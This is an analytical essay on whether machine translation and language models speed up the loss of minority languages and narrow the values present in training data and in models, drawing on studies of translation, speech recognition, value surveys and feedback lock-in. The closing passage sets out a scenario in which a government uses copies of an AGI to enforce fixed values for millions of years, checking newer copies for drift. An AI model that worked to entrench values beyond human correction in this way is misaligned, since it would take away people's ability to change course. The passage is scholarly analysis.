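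Suppose that in the model, 80% of people speak the dominant language and the exponent *a* is 1.31, the value Abrams and Strogatz found. Lowering *s* from 0.6 to 0.5, which gives the two languages equal status, cuts the rate of shift by about half. The shift continues because the dominant language still has more speakers. It reverses only if *s* falls below about 0.39, which means the minority language would need the higher status. Translation could plausibly make a dominant language less necessary, but it is hard to see how it alone would make a minority language more prestigious.

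Machine translation can replace language skills in business. Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu (2018), in *The effect of machine translation on international trade*, found that American exports through eBay to Spanish-speaking Latin America rose by 17.5% when the site introduced automatic translation. *Breaking the Language Barriers?* reports that after Google Translate began translating a language into English, American financial analysts made more accurate forecasts for companies with substantial business in countries where that language is spoken. Analysts with limited language skills improved most. Google Translate added languages at different times, so a general improvement in forecasting is unlikely to explain the result.

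Employers also seem to have responded. Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after Google released Translate as an app in 2010. Where people used it more, the number of translators grew more slowly or fell, and employers' demand for Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French and German weakened. Demand for languages held up better in IT and engineering. Because areas that use translation software more may differ in other ways, the researchers used an instrumental variable, a factor that affects use of the app but should affect translators' jobs only through that use. They also ran placebo tests, which look for effects where there should be none. In an essay on the study, Frey estimates that there were about 28,000 fewer new translator jobs between 2010 and 2023 than there would have been otherwise.

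An earlier OECD study, *Not lost in translation*, seems to contradict this. It tracked online vacancies for language professionals in ten countries from 2015 to 2019. According to *AI is a Partner for Language Translators, Not a Replacement* (2023), by Lightcast, which supplied the data, translation apps had not reduced the number of postings. But postings can hold steady or rise even if there would have been more without translation software. Llanos-Paredes and Frey's comparison between places is better suited to detecting such an effect, although it covers only one country.

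The American results don't directly support the hopeful argument, because English is the dominant language in the United States. That argument requires employers in Reykjavík to stop asking for English, or employers in Bishkek to stop asking for Russian, and neither study tested this. In the United States, lower demand for Spanish reduces bilingual Americans' advantage at work, which gives Spanish-speaking parents one less reason to pass the language on. The same software could therefore weaken minority languages in some countries and help them in others.

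Frey hopes that translation will let small firms in cities such as Nairobi and Dhaka sell services abroad. That might keep more work in local languages, but only if colleagues use those languages with each other. A Kenyan firm that already works in English could gain customers without anyone speaking more Swahili or Kikuyu.

Translation could also remove a reason to learn a minority language. Newser's *We may have to rethink foreign language classes* reports that the number of language students is falling in several countries and that AI translation is probably only one of the causes. The effect should depend on why people learn. A migrant in Iceland who needs Icelandic to read official letters can now translate them with a phone. A Māori adult learning te reo already speaks English and usually wants a connection to family and ancestors, which a translation doesn't provide. Translation is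 therefore more likely to harm small state languages with many newcomers than languages that people learn mainly for identity.

### Tools for more than a thousand languages

Machine translation can reduce the need for dominant languages only if it works in other languages. Meta's researchers have recently extended both speech recognition and translation to about 1,600 languages, though quality varies enormously.

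Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Omnilingual ASR*, present a speech recogniser for more than 1,600 languages, over 500 of which no earlier system had covered. They measured errors in characters rather than words. For 78% of the 1,570 languages in one comparison, the best model made at most one error in ten characters. The results depended heavily on how much transcribed speech was available:

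| Training data per language | Languages tested | Share with character error below 10% |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 hours | 249 | 95% |
| 10 to 50 hours | 881 | 95% |
| Less than 10 hours | 546 | 36% |

A character error rate of 10% is a much weaker standard than Te Hiku's word error rate of 10%. If errors fell at random, a five-letter word would have no errors with probability 0.9^5 ≈ 0.59, so about four in ten such words would contain a mistake. Real errors tend to cluster, which makes the true share lower. The type of speech matters too. A related model got 2.9% of characters wrong on MMS-Lab, part of a mostly religious collection, but 20.3% on recordings that Meta had newly commissioned. The two sets contain different languages, so the type of speech may account for only part of the gap.

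The system can also attempt to transcribe a language it was not trained on if given a few recordings with transcripts. With ten examples, the error rate on 32 such languages averaged 14.4%, compared with 26.3% for the better of two models that had no examples. A community could use the system to get a rough first draft to correct, without a large budget or a team of engineers.

*Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) reports usable translation from about 1,600 languages and into about 1,200, where "usable" means only better than trivial. It estimates that the number of languages models understand sufficiently well has doubled from about 200 to just over 400, roughly 6% of the world's total. Writing in a language is harder for models than understanding it. When tested on translating Bible passages from English into 1,560 languages, many existing models produced text that barely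 resembled the target language, even where they could partly understand it. Meta's specialised models did better, and the smaller ones, which can run on much cheaper computers, matched or beat a general model with 70 billion parameters.

This imbalance weakens the economic argument. A system that can translate from a language but not into it helps outsiders read what its speakers say, but the speakers still need the dominant language to read a contract or a medical leaflet.

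For languages with almost no text, people can sometimes write the rules for a translation tool by hand. Jared Coleman, a computer scientist and member of the Big Pine Paiute Tribe in California, combined a language model with rules for the grammar and vocabulary of Owens Valley Paiute. Native speakers and teachers helped to train the tool, which is still at an early stage. According to WHYY, it doesn't invent a translation when it lacks the words, which is valuable when few people can correct its mistakes.

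### From access to daily use

Keren and colleagues argue that the lack of speech technology accelerates language shift, because young people turn to languages that offer digital tools. They cite Kornai, but Kornai treated digital extinction as largely independent of endangerment offline. The claim may be right, but it needs evidence that young people speak a language more after they get such tools for it.

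The linguist Ross Perlin doubts that AI will slow language shift. In *AI Won’t Protect Endangered Languages* (The Dial, 2024), Perlin argues that chatbots aren't speakers, because they produce text without intention or a life among other people. Perlin's example is Seke, which has about 700 speakers from five villages in Nepal, many of whom now live in New York. It has no dictionary, no books and no agreed writing system. People usually learn it by being born into a Seke family, marrying into one or living with one. Perlin fears that a model could standardise such a language almost overnight, and would rather see money go to documentation and to communities' own efforts.

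People learn from dictionaries, which don't speak, so whether a chatbot truly speaks doesn't settle whether it can help them learn. Perlin's practical points are stronger. People must agree on how to write a language before they can transcribe even ten examples. The trouble with *wh* and *h* in Māori also shows that a model can erase a dialect's distinctive features, and Seke has far fewer people who could catch such an error. But Perlin's contrast between bots and community movements doesn't fit Te Hiku, where a community organisation built the technology and speakers decide when it is ready.

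*Data colonialism and indigenous languages in AI* (2026) reviews how AI projects for Irish, Māori, Guaraní and Inuktitut handle consent, ownership and cultural representation. It concludes that real community control is vital for both ethical AI and meaningful language revival. These are good reasons to prefer some projects to others, but a project could meet all of these standards while its users' children went on speaking English.

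No one appears to have measured whether any of these tools has made people speak a minority language more often. Leoni and colleagues report the recogniser's errors but not its effect on conversation, and the number of recordings people donated reflects their enthusiasm for the campaign, not which language they speak at home. Te Hiku's work should improve Māori's grades for documentation and new media on UNESCO's scale. Transmission between generations is a separate factor, and Māori families were trying to restore it decades before the recogniser existed, so a rise in the number of speakers wouldn't by itself show that the technology helped.

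In a fairly simple trial, Te Hiku could invite parents who are learning Māori, give a random half of them a speaking assistant for a year, and record how much Māori each family used at meals before and after. If the parents' pronunciation improved but their children did not hear more Māori, the tool would have widened access without affecting transmission.

Iceland could repeat its survey of children and add questions about AI. Asking the same questions in the Faroe Islands would provide a comparison if AI assistants were clearly worse in Faroese than in Icelandic. The most useful question would be which language children use with their friends, since a child may speak perfect Icelandic to an assistant but English with classmates.

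## Whether fewer languages in the data means fewer values in the model

If Icelanders wrote more in English, later models would have less Icelandic to learn from. Those models would learn fewer values only if Icelandic text expressed different values from English text and models took their values from the mix of text they trained on. Researchers have tested parts of this by giving models the questionnaires that social scientists give to people.

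### Languages on the web and in training data

Estimates of how much of the web is in English vary widely. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026, followed by Spanish at 6.0% and German at 5.9%. OBDILCI's *www state of multilingualism* estimates shares of pages instead of sites, and puts English at 20% and Chinese at 19%.

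There is no sign that English's share of the web has grown since chatbots arrived. W3Techs' *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* shows English at 55.6% of sites in 2015, 63.6% in 2022 and 49.4% in January 2026. Over the same years, German fell from 6.0% to 2.0% and then recovered. That many German websites can't have disappeared and come back, so much of the movement probably comes from changes in how W3Techs counts.

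Developers rarely publish the mixture of languages they train on. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 model releases whose weights anyone can download. Only two met its standard for reporting the languages in the pretraining data. Llama 2's documentation met it, but Llama 3.1's did not.

Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, estimated the mix of languages in models' training data from the models' output. They had each model generate 100,000 passages without a prompt, assuming that its output would reflect its training data, and identified the language of each passage. For Llama 2, the resulting ranking of languages agreed well with the one Meta had reported (rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.80 for two sizes of the model). This agreement supports the ranking more than the exact percentages, so the estimates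 are rough.

A single number can summarize how evenly text is spread across languages. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the languages' shares, the effective number of languages is

1 / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …).

The sum in the denominator is the probability that two randomly chosen pieces of text are in the same language. Four languages with equal shares have an effective number of 4. With shares of 50%, 20%, 20% and 10%, the sum is 0.34 and the effective number is 2.9. If the largest language grows to 70% and the others shrink to 12%, 12% and 6%, the sum is about 0.52 and the effective number falls to 1.9. By this measure, the collection has lost about a third of its diversity, even though it still contains all four languages.

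The table applies the same formula to the shares Takase and Honda estimated. It treats the languages they did not list separately as negligible.

| Text | English | Chinese | Russian | Spanish | Effective number of languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample of Common Crawl | 43.0% | 4.1% | 9.8% | 5.1% | 4.8 |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | 74.9% | 3.1% | 1.3% | 6.2% | 1.8 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 73.4% | 22.8% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.7 |
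| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 92.3% | 2.6% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 1.2 |

The drop from Common Crawl, the public web archive, to any of the three models is larger than the drop in the example, and it happens without anyone changing the language they write in. Developers can also raise the share of languages other than English. *ModernELECTRA* (2026) describes a model for classifying and searching text, not writing it, whose developers cut English from 47.5% of the data in the first stage of training to 29.8% in the third. They also set the other languages' shares in proportion to the square root of the available text, so a language with a hundred times as much text as another gets only ten times the share. Under that rule, a language that lost half its text would lose only about 29% of its weight. So if people wrote less in a language, developers could offset much of the effect on training data, or make it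 worse.

### Giving value surveys to models

The World Values Survey asks national samples of adults in dozens of countries much the same questions about religion, family, politics, migration and similar subjects. A researcher can give a model one of these questions and its answer scale several times, then measure how far the model's answers are from those of a country's respondents.

Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, compared models' answers with national averages on 94 questions for 21 pairs of a country and a language, such as Kenya and Swahili. They asked GPT-4o and the older GPT-4-turbo each question in the local language, told the model to answer as a citizen of the country, and averaged three attempts. They counted an error if the result differed from the national average by at least half of that average. For example, if Kenyans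 averaged 8 on a scale from 1 to 10, a result of 4 from the model would count as an error.

GPT-4o made more than five times as many errors for the languages with the least online text as for those with the most. Across the 21 pairs, the logarithm of a language's share of websites explained 44% of the variance in GPT-4o's error rates and 72% in GPT-4-turbo's. Both calculations use the same web shares, so the difference comes from the models. The link was weaker for GPT-4o because it did better than GPT-4-turbo for low-resource languages and worse for some high-resource ones, particularly American English.

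The error rule is uneven. When people average 2 out of 10, a model that answers 3 is wrong, but when they average 8, an answer of 5 is acceptable. Kazemi and colleagues tried other thresholds and still found a link, though it was weaker at the strictest levels. They also left out Mandarin, which had an unusually high error rate, and found a weaker link when they removed English, Spanish and Portuguese. Countries whose languages have little online text also tend to be poorer, and in some of them people can't write freely online, so text volume may be a proxy for other differences.

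Kazemi and colleagues asked the models to imitate citizens of each country, so their results show how well a model can represent a country's values on request. A model could predict Nigerians' answers accurately and still give everyone advice based on American values. Less text in a language might therefore make models worse at imitating its speakers without changing the values the models express unprompted.

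### What newer models answer

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared ten Chinese and ten American models with thousands of people in both countries, using a questionnaire on moral judgments and 19 World Values Survey questions on whether actions such as divorce or euthanasia can be justified. All the models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the survey questions, the Chinese models leaned less toward American answers, but the difference was only about a tenth as large as the lean itself. Asking in Chinese or telling a model that it was Chinese reduced the lean only a little.

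*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) uses a similar result to argue against training data as the explanation. AceGPT, a model for Arabic, did not move toward Arab values, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models did not move toward Chinese ones, although their developers had trained them on a lot of Chinese text. But Takase and Honda estimate that Qwen 2.5's training data was 78% English and only 16% Chinese, and AceGPT's developers started from Llama 2, whose training data was about 90% English. Neither model is a good test of what happens when most of the text is in a language other than English. The paper's other explanation is that the survey may not measure models' values well, since researchers usually ask only ten questions, in English.

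If models learned each language's values along with its vocabulary, asking a question in Hindi should bring a model's answer closer to Hindi speakers' answers. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested this with 101 questions, seven languages and four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On a scale where 0 means identical answers and 1 the greatest possible difference, changing the language moved the models' answers by 0.11 to 0.14. But the answers hardly came closer to those of the language's speakers, and for three of the four models they moved slightly further away.

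The models came closer to the human answers when Wedgwood and colleagues asked them to predict how a person from a given country would answer. GPT-5.4's distance from the human answers fell by about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270. The model must have learned something about those countries' values that its own answers did not reflect. It predicted views on religion and gender roles better than trust in institutions or attitudes to democracy.

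Personal advice shows a similar lean. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) gave three leading models ten everyday dilemmas from people in ten countries. Overall, the advice was more individualist than the survey answers of people in those countries, especially for Nigeria. The exception was Japan, where the advice was more traditional than people's current views. When the researchers wrote in the local language, Claude's advice became more collectivist, Gemini's became more individualist, and GPT-5.4's stayed about the same.

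In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write passages for, against and neutral on 14 political topics in 16 languages, rather than answer multiple-choice questions. They then measured where each model's neutral passages fell between its passages for and against. The language of the prompt explained about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model. But 88% of all the variation came from how the researchers worded the request within one language, and the pattern across languages didn't match any map of cultural values better than chance. All the models also received the same translated phrases, so the effect of language may partly come from the translations.

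A model that gets better at a language doesn't reliably answer more like the people who speak it. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) compared successive models from Google's Gemma family and OpenAI. As the models improved in Portuguese, their answers came closer to those of Portuguese speakers, but the results in other languages were inconsistent.

Surveys may also fail to show how a model would behave in an ordinary conversation. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models' answers changed when they could write freely or when the prompt changed slightly. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, note that direct questions often produce the neutral answers that safety training encourages. They used everyday dilemmas instead, and could then shift three models' values by changing the models' internal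 activity, without retraining. Because these measurements are so unstable, the shared lean toward American or individualist answers, which researchers found with different questions and different models, is more credible than any exact distance between a model's values and a country's.

### Why values could narrow less than languages, or more

The effective number of languages would predict the loss of values only if everyone writing in a language held the same view and nobody writing in another language shared it. In the four-language example, the number of views would then fall by the same 35% as the number of languages.

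Real opinions overlap across languages. Suppose 60% of people who write in the largest language answer yes to a yes-or-no question, as do 50%, 40% and 30% of those who write in the other three. At the original shares, yes answers make up 51% of the text. After the largest language's share grows to 70%, they make up 54.6%. The effective number of views, calculated with the same formula, falls from 2.00 to 1.98, a drop of less than 1%.

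There is good evidence of such overlap. Kazemi and colleagues found that English-speaking respondents disagreed with each other more than speakers of most other languages did. On the moral questionnaire that Haslett and colleagues used, the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's. The two countries still differ, but a person's language only weakly predicts their answers.

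People also keep their values when they change languages. A devout Kyrgyz speaker who starts writing in Russian is still devout, and her posts would add to the range of views in Russian. The training data as a whole might then lose no values. It would lose some if her children took on different values at a Russian school, or if her AI assistant made her phrasing less distinctive, as AI suggestions did for Indian writers.

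The fall could be larger than expected from the languages alone if a model turns a small majority in its data into a single answer. If each yes share in the example were two points lower, the overall share of yes answers in the text would rise only from 49% to 52.6% with the change, but a model that always gave the most common answer would switch from no to yes.

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a less extreme version of this effect. They chose survey questions that the majorities of two American groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, answered differently. They then trained three small models on these questions, varying the share of one group's answers from 0% to 100%. On questions covered in training, the models gave the more common answer more often than it appeared in the data. On other questions, they also moved toward the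 group whose answers were more common in training, but by less. Amplification was weaker when the models reasoned before answering. Smaller models trained on these models' output picked up the same preferences, even when the output contained no explicit opinion questions.

The experiment found that a model's answers can be more one-sided than the variety in its training data suggests. But it used English questions and opinions that the researchers had selected for disagreement, so it doesn't show how much changing each language's share of the data would matter.

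### Pretraining or post-training as the source of values

In pretraining, a model learns from text by thousands or millions of people. In post-training, developers teach it how to respond, often with a much smaller set of examples. If its values come mainly from post-training, the languages on the web affect them less.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through post-training and repeatedly asked them questions such as whether to stop immigration. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, usually set the model's position early. When a small Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, its neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. With Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions, neutral answers barely changed,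 but support for immigration rose by 15 points.

Fine-tuning on people's preferences between pairs of answers usually changed the models less, because both answers in a pair often expressed similar values. There were exceptions, such as one method that raised supportive answers on climate change by 27 points. Bhatia and colleagues did not test pretraining, so they can't say how much of a model's values come from it.

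*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) also favours post-training as the explanation. It reports that models reflect the values of their creators and says developers are unlikely to substantially skew data as large and varied as the web. Pretraining could still be the explanation, because developers can choose mostly English text for its quality or quantity without intending to favour anyone's values. The result also fits poorly with the American answers that Haslett and colleagues got from Chinese models.

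Other evidence suggests that the effects of pretraining persist after post-training. Developers often build a reward model, which scores another model's answers during post-training, from an existing language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama leaned toward words about achievement and independence, and those built on Gemma toward words about warmth and connection. More preference data reduced some of these differences, but in one kind of reward model a large gap remained after training on more than 630,000 human preferences. Llama and Gemma differ in many ways besides language, so nobody knows whether the share of each language in their training data contributed. Islam and Zaman also cite an experiment by Minder and colleagues in which changes to pretraining affected models' behavior even after identical post-training.

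However, *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) found no stable effect on values when researchers changed only the last part of pretraining. A difference that appeared under one way of scoring the answers reversed under another. The change did affect how readily the models learned to refuse requests.

Post-training probably influences the opinions a model states more than pretraining does, at least in the small models that researchers have studied closely. Pretraining has more influence on which views the model knows well enough to describe. But post-training data could narrow too. Like WildChat, it can come from conversations with chatbots, where many speakers of other languages use English. An earlier OpenAI model wrote WildChat's replies, so that model's values entered the training data along with those of the users.

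To test this directly, researchers could pretrain two models on the same amount of text about the same subjects in the same four languages, one with language shares of 50%, 20%, 20% and 10% and the other with 70%, 12%, 12% and 6%. After identical post-training, they would ask both models questions about values, first for the models' own answers and then for predictions of what people in each country would say. If only the predictions differed, the change in language shares would have reduced knowledge of people's values without changing the values the models expressed.

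### Endangered languages and mid-sized ones

Most endangered languages have too little text to affect these totals, and many would not be counted at all. Thom Vaughan, an engineer at the Common Crawl Foundation, writes that the software used to label the archive's pages can identify only 160 languages.

Even much better-documented minority languages make up a tiny part of the data. *MrBERT* (2026) describes another model for classifying text and gives a full breakdown of the model's 6.1 trillion tokens by language. About 67% are English, 0.015% Welsh, 0.010% Irish and 0.003% Occitan. If all the Welsh, Irish and Occitan text disappeared, the effective number of languages would change by less than 0.1%.

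Shifts among larger languages would matter far more. If people writing in each of the other languages in the Common Crawl sample moved a tenth of their text into English, English's share would grow from 43% to about 49%, and the effective number of languages would fall from 4.8 to 3.9.

Having many speakers doesn't guarantee much text either. Kazemi and colleagues list Hausa, which has 54 million native speakers, at only 0.0001% of websites. If Hausa speakers began writing in English, the totals would barely change, but models could lose much of what little they can learn from Hausa text. Because there is so little of it, more Hausa text might help a model considerably, though text in other languages can also help. Bush and colleagues cite work in which adding text in other languages improved models of low-resource languages as much as adding up to a third more text in the language itself.

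The effective number is also a poor guide to rare values, because squaring the shares means small languages barely affect it. Worldwide measures of grammatical diversity can hide local losses in a similar way. *Grambank reveals the importance of genealogical constraints on linguistic diversity* (2023) estimates that if threatened languages disappeared, the world's range of grammatical structures would shrink only moderately, but nothing would remain in northern Australia, where every Indigenous language is under threat. Likewise, a model could keep nearly all the values in the world's text and still have no record of one community's values.

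### Knowledge that only one language holds

A community's knowledge is more likely than its values to be unique to it. Many peoples value caring for the sick, but perhaps only one knows that a certain plant treats a certain illness.

In 2021 the ecologists Rodrigo Cámara-Leret and Jordi Bascompte compiled 12,495 medicinal uses of 3,597 plant species, known to speakers of 236 Indigenous languages in North America, north-west Amazonia and New Guinea. According to the University of Zurich's *Language Extinction Triggers Loss of Unique Medicinal Knowledge*, more than 75% of the uses were known in only one language. Threatened languages accounted for over 86% of this unique knowledge in North America and Amazonia, and 31% in New Guinea. By contrast, fewer than 5% of the plant species were under threat.

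A use counts as "unique" here if the records mention it for only one language. Popular Science's *Indigenous languages hold the keys to medicinal forest libraries* reports that the researchers sorted the uses into 20 broad categories, such as digestive problems. Broad categories make it harder for a use to count as unique, but gaps in the records make it easier, because neighbouring communities may know the same remedy even if nobody wrote it down.

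Cámara-Leret, Roehrdanz and Bascompte (2026), in *The forest of knowledge under global change*, gathered 90,536 reports of how people in Amazonia use plants for food, building and medicine. They found that 74% of the uses were recorded in only one culture each. But the literature has large gaps. Five cultures supplied 47% of the reports, and half of Amazonia's Indigenous groups did not appear at all. The researchers estimate that losing the threatened languages would shrink the region's recorded knowledge by 26%, on the worst-case assumption that all knowledge recorded from a language disappears with it.

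That assumption is too pessimistic for a language model. The reports come from 700 publications, and Cámara-Leret and colleagues have released their data, so a model could learn a remedy from a published account after the last speaker of the language has died. Conversely, speakers of a healthy language may know a great deal that no model can learn because nobody has written it down. The decline of an oral language mostly deprives training data of knowledge that someone might later have recorded.

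Among people, knowledge and language seem to decline together. *Language and ethnobiological skills decline precipitously in Papua New Guinea* (2021) reports that, among students from communities speaking a total of 392 languages, those with weaker skills in their Indigenous language also knew less about local birds and the traditional uses of plants. Many of the bird and plant names have no established translation into Tok Pisin or English, which makes the knowledge harder to pass on in those languages. But schooling, city life and modern medicine can reduce both language skills and this knowledge, and people sometimes lose the knowledge even when their language is not in decline.

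## Whether the narrowing could become permanent

If models came to express a narrower range of values, developers could train the next ones on more varied text. But that would help less if the people writing the text had already adopted the views the models express. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose a feedback loop that could have this effect. Models learn beliefs from people, repeat them in an authoritative tone, and learn them again from what those people go on to write. The loop would end in lock-in, where a set of ideas or values stays dominant and is very hard to change.

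### A group that hears its own echo

In a simple example, 100 people are estimating the average height of the trees in a forest. Each of them measures some trees every day, with random errors, and also asks the same AI. The AI bases its answer on what all 100 currently believe, but they treat it as independent evidence. The answer partly reflects each person's own earlier belief, so they count that belief twice and become more confident in it. They then report it back to the AI, which passes the extra confidence on to everyone.

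In the mathematical version, a belief has a mean and a precision, which is 1 divided by the variance and represents confidence. To combine two beliefs, a person adds the precisions and averages the means, giving more weight to the more precise belief. This is the right method if the two sources are independent. Trust works as a discount: the AI multiplies each person's precision by λ₁, and each person multiplies the AI's by λ₂. Qiu and colleagues count the AI among the N members of the group, so there are N − 1 people. If each person holds one unit of confidence, the AI receives (N − 1)·λ₁ units, and each person gets back

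(N − 1)·λ₁·λ₂.

If this product is below 1, each echo is weaker than the last, and the daily measurements lead everyone to the truth. If it is above 1, the echoes grow exponentially while the measurements add evidence at a steady rate, so new measurements soon have almost no effect. The group grows more certain of an answer that depends mostly on the random errors in its early measurements. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group then has zero probability of settling on the exact truth.

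With 100 people and trust of 0.1 in each direction, the product is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, exactly at the threshold. Beliefs still converge on the truth there, but people become more certain than their evidence warrants. Small changes in trust on either side of this point make a large difference:

| Trust in each direction | Strength of the echo after one round trip | After ten round trips |
|---|---|---|
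| 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.11 | 1.21 | 6.7 |

Qiu and colleagues consider the condition for lock-in fairly weak, since trust only slightly above 0.1 is enough. But the condition is weak only if trust stays the same as the group grows, and they note that people tend to give each member of a large group less weight. If the AI gives each person a weight of 1/(N − 1), in effect averaging their beliefs, the product is λ₂, and lock-in requires people to trust the AI more than they trust themselves, regardless of the number of users.

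The proof also doesn't show how wrong the group would be. The locked-in answer could be close to the truth, since it draws on 100 people's measurements. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the loop would be weaker with fact-checking or with abilities that AI models acquire without learning from people, but their model includes neither.

### Questions with no true answer

On a question of values, there may be no truth for the measurements to approach. Qiu and colleagues don't work through this case, but their equations give a simple result if each person's experience keeps pointing to a different answer and the AI has no view of its own. Let K stand for the product (N − 1)·λ₁·λ₂. When K is below 1, each person's view eventually settles at

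(1 − K) × the person's own view + K × the average view.

Suppose that 90 of 100 users would rate the importance of obedience in children at 8 out of 10, and the other ten would rate it at 2. The average is 7.4. If K is 0.5, each group moves halfway to the average, the majority from 8 to 7.7 and the minority from 2 to 4.7. The gap between them halves, and the minority moves nine times as far as the majority. At K = 1 the gap disappears. Values therefore become less varied even when K is well below the threshold for lock-in, and the people who move furthest are those in the smallest groups of users, as speakers of small languages usually would be.

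Post-training gives real models positions of their own, so they aren't neutral averages of their users' opinions. People who trusted such a model could all move toward its position even if it learned nothing from them. That would also narrow the range of values, but the developer could reverse the pressure by changing the model.

Language fits this account less well, because an assistant normally replies in the user's language, not in an average of all its users' languages. The Abrams-Strogatz model describes a more relevant feedback, in which a language attracts fewer people as its share of speakers falls. The effects on a person are also harder to undo. An adult can later drop an opinion picked up from a chatbot, but someone who grew up in Gapun without Taiap can't start speaking it just by deciding to.

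### One hundred simulated Redditors

Qiu and colleagues next ran the loop with written opinions instead of numbers. GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, played both the 100 members of a group and the authority they consulted. The opinions came from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, and covered four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round the authority saw the group's beliefs and stated one of its own, and the members then updated theirs.

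In all four simulations, opinions converged near 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from one extreme position to the other. For example, the group began in two camps, averaging about 0.5, on whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring earlier. After 200 rounds, nearly everyone was around 0.9.

Averaging alone would have left that group near the middle, so something else must have pushed it to one end. The instructions are a likely cause. Members were told to state a belief in fewer than ten words, take an unambiguous stance and not call the issue complex, and the authority was asked to choose one of the group's existing beliefs. The same model also played everyone, so its own leanings could have produced agreement without any feedback. To separate these causes, researchers could compare this authority with one that never sees the group's beliefs. Qiu and colleagues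 also want future simulations to give members new evidence, since a belief is locked in only if people keep it despite contrary evidence.

### What happened when ChatGPT changed versions

Qiu and colleagues looked for the loop among real people by analyzing WildChat, which contains 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models on a free website over a year. They removed nearly 98,000 conversations that looked automated, then had a model list the concepts in each remaining conversation. They arranged about 5.4 million of these concepts in a hierarchy from general groups to specific concepts. Their main tests used only the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

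Their main measure, lineage diversity, depends on how far apart two randomly chosen concepts are in the tree. If the tree has T concepts and the smallest branch that contains both has t, then

diversity = 1 − log(average of T/t) / log(T).

The diversity measure is very sensitive to repetition, so it could fall a long way if a few more people sent the same kind of request. In a tree of a million concepts, two unrelated ones meet only at the root, so T/t is 1. If all pairs were unrelated, diversity would be 1. If every pair shared a branch of 1,000 concepts, it would be 0.5. It would also be about 0.5 if 999 of every 1,000 pairs were unrelated and the other pair was the same concept twice, because T/t for that pair is a million, which raises the average to about 1,000.

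Over the whole period, the diversity of value-related concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have used the two models for different tasks, but they don't think this fully explains the difference. They also suggest that diversity can rise as people discover new uses for a chatbot.

If the feedback loop exists, the trend in diversity should change when a model trained on newer human data replaces an older one. Qiu and colleagues therefore tested whether the trend bent abruptly on the dates when the website switched versions, since most other influences change gradually. On the main measure, it bent downward at all three switches, two for GPT-3.5 and one for GPT-4. The evidence is weakest for the second GPT-3.5 switch, where four of the six diversity measures showed no significant fall and one of those four showed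 a slight rise.

They also followed individuals among the most active 1% of users, adjusting for their language, the date and how much they used the site. All six measures showed lower diversity after updates, but only two of the differences were statistically significant. The main measure narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07).

These results give some evidence that people's conversations became less varied after updates, but much weaker evidence of a feedback loop. A new version may write better code or refuse different requests, so people will ask it for different things. Their conversations could then become more alike even if the model had learned nothing from earlier users. The data include only three switches, and the GPT-4 data have a four-month gap, so a coincidence is hard to rule out. Qiu and colleagues say they don't yet know why the drops occurred and call the evidence preliminary.

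The measure also tracks subjects, not opinions. "Abortion" is the same concept whether the writer is for or against it, so everyone on the site could come to agree about abortion without changing the score. The measure could not detect language shift either, because the model listed every concept in English. If an Indonesian user switched to English but kept asking about the same things, the diversity score would stay the same.

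To test the loop directly, an AI company could randomly assign users to one of two models, one updated on recent conversations and the other given the same update without those conversations, and then survey both groups' opinions over several months. Qiu and colleagues suggest that outside researchers could run similar experiments with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies.

### Values that could last for millions of years

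In the mathematical model, lock-in lasts only as long as people's trust in the AI. If they discounted its answers enough to bring the product below 1, and kept doing so, the old echoes would fade and people's own measurements would eventually correct their beliefs. A narrow range of values would need some other support to last for centuries.

In *AGI and lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might provide that support. AGI is AI that could do almost any intellectual work a person can. The philosopher William MacAskill summarizes the method in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A government with no serious rivals could write a constitution, train an AGI to enforce it and store copies of the AGI in many places. The government could occasionally restart an original copy to check that newer systems had not drifted from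 the constitution. Finnveden and colleagues think institutions set up this way could pursue almost any set of values for at least millions of years.

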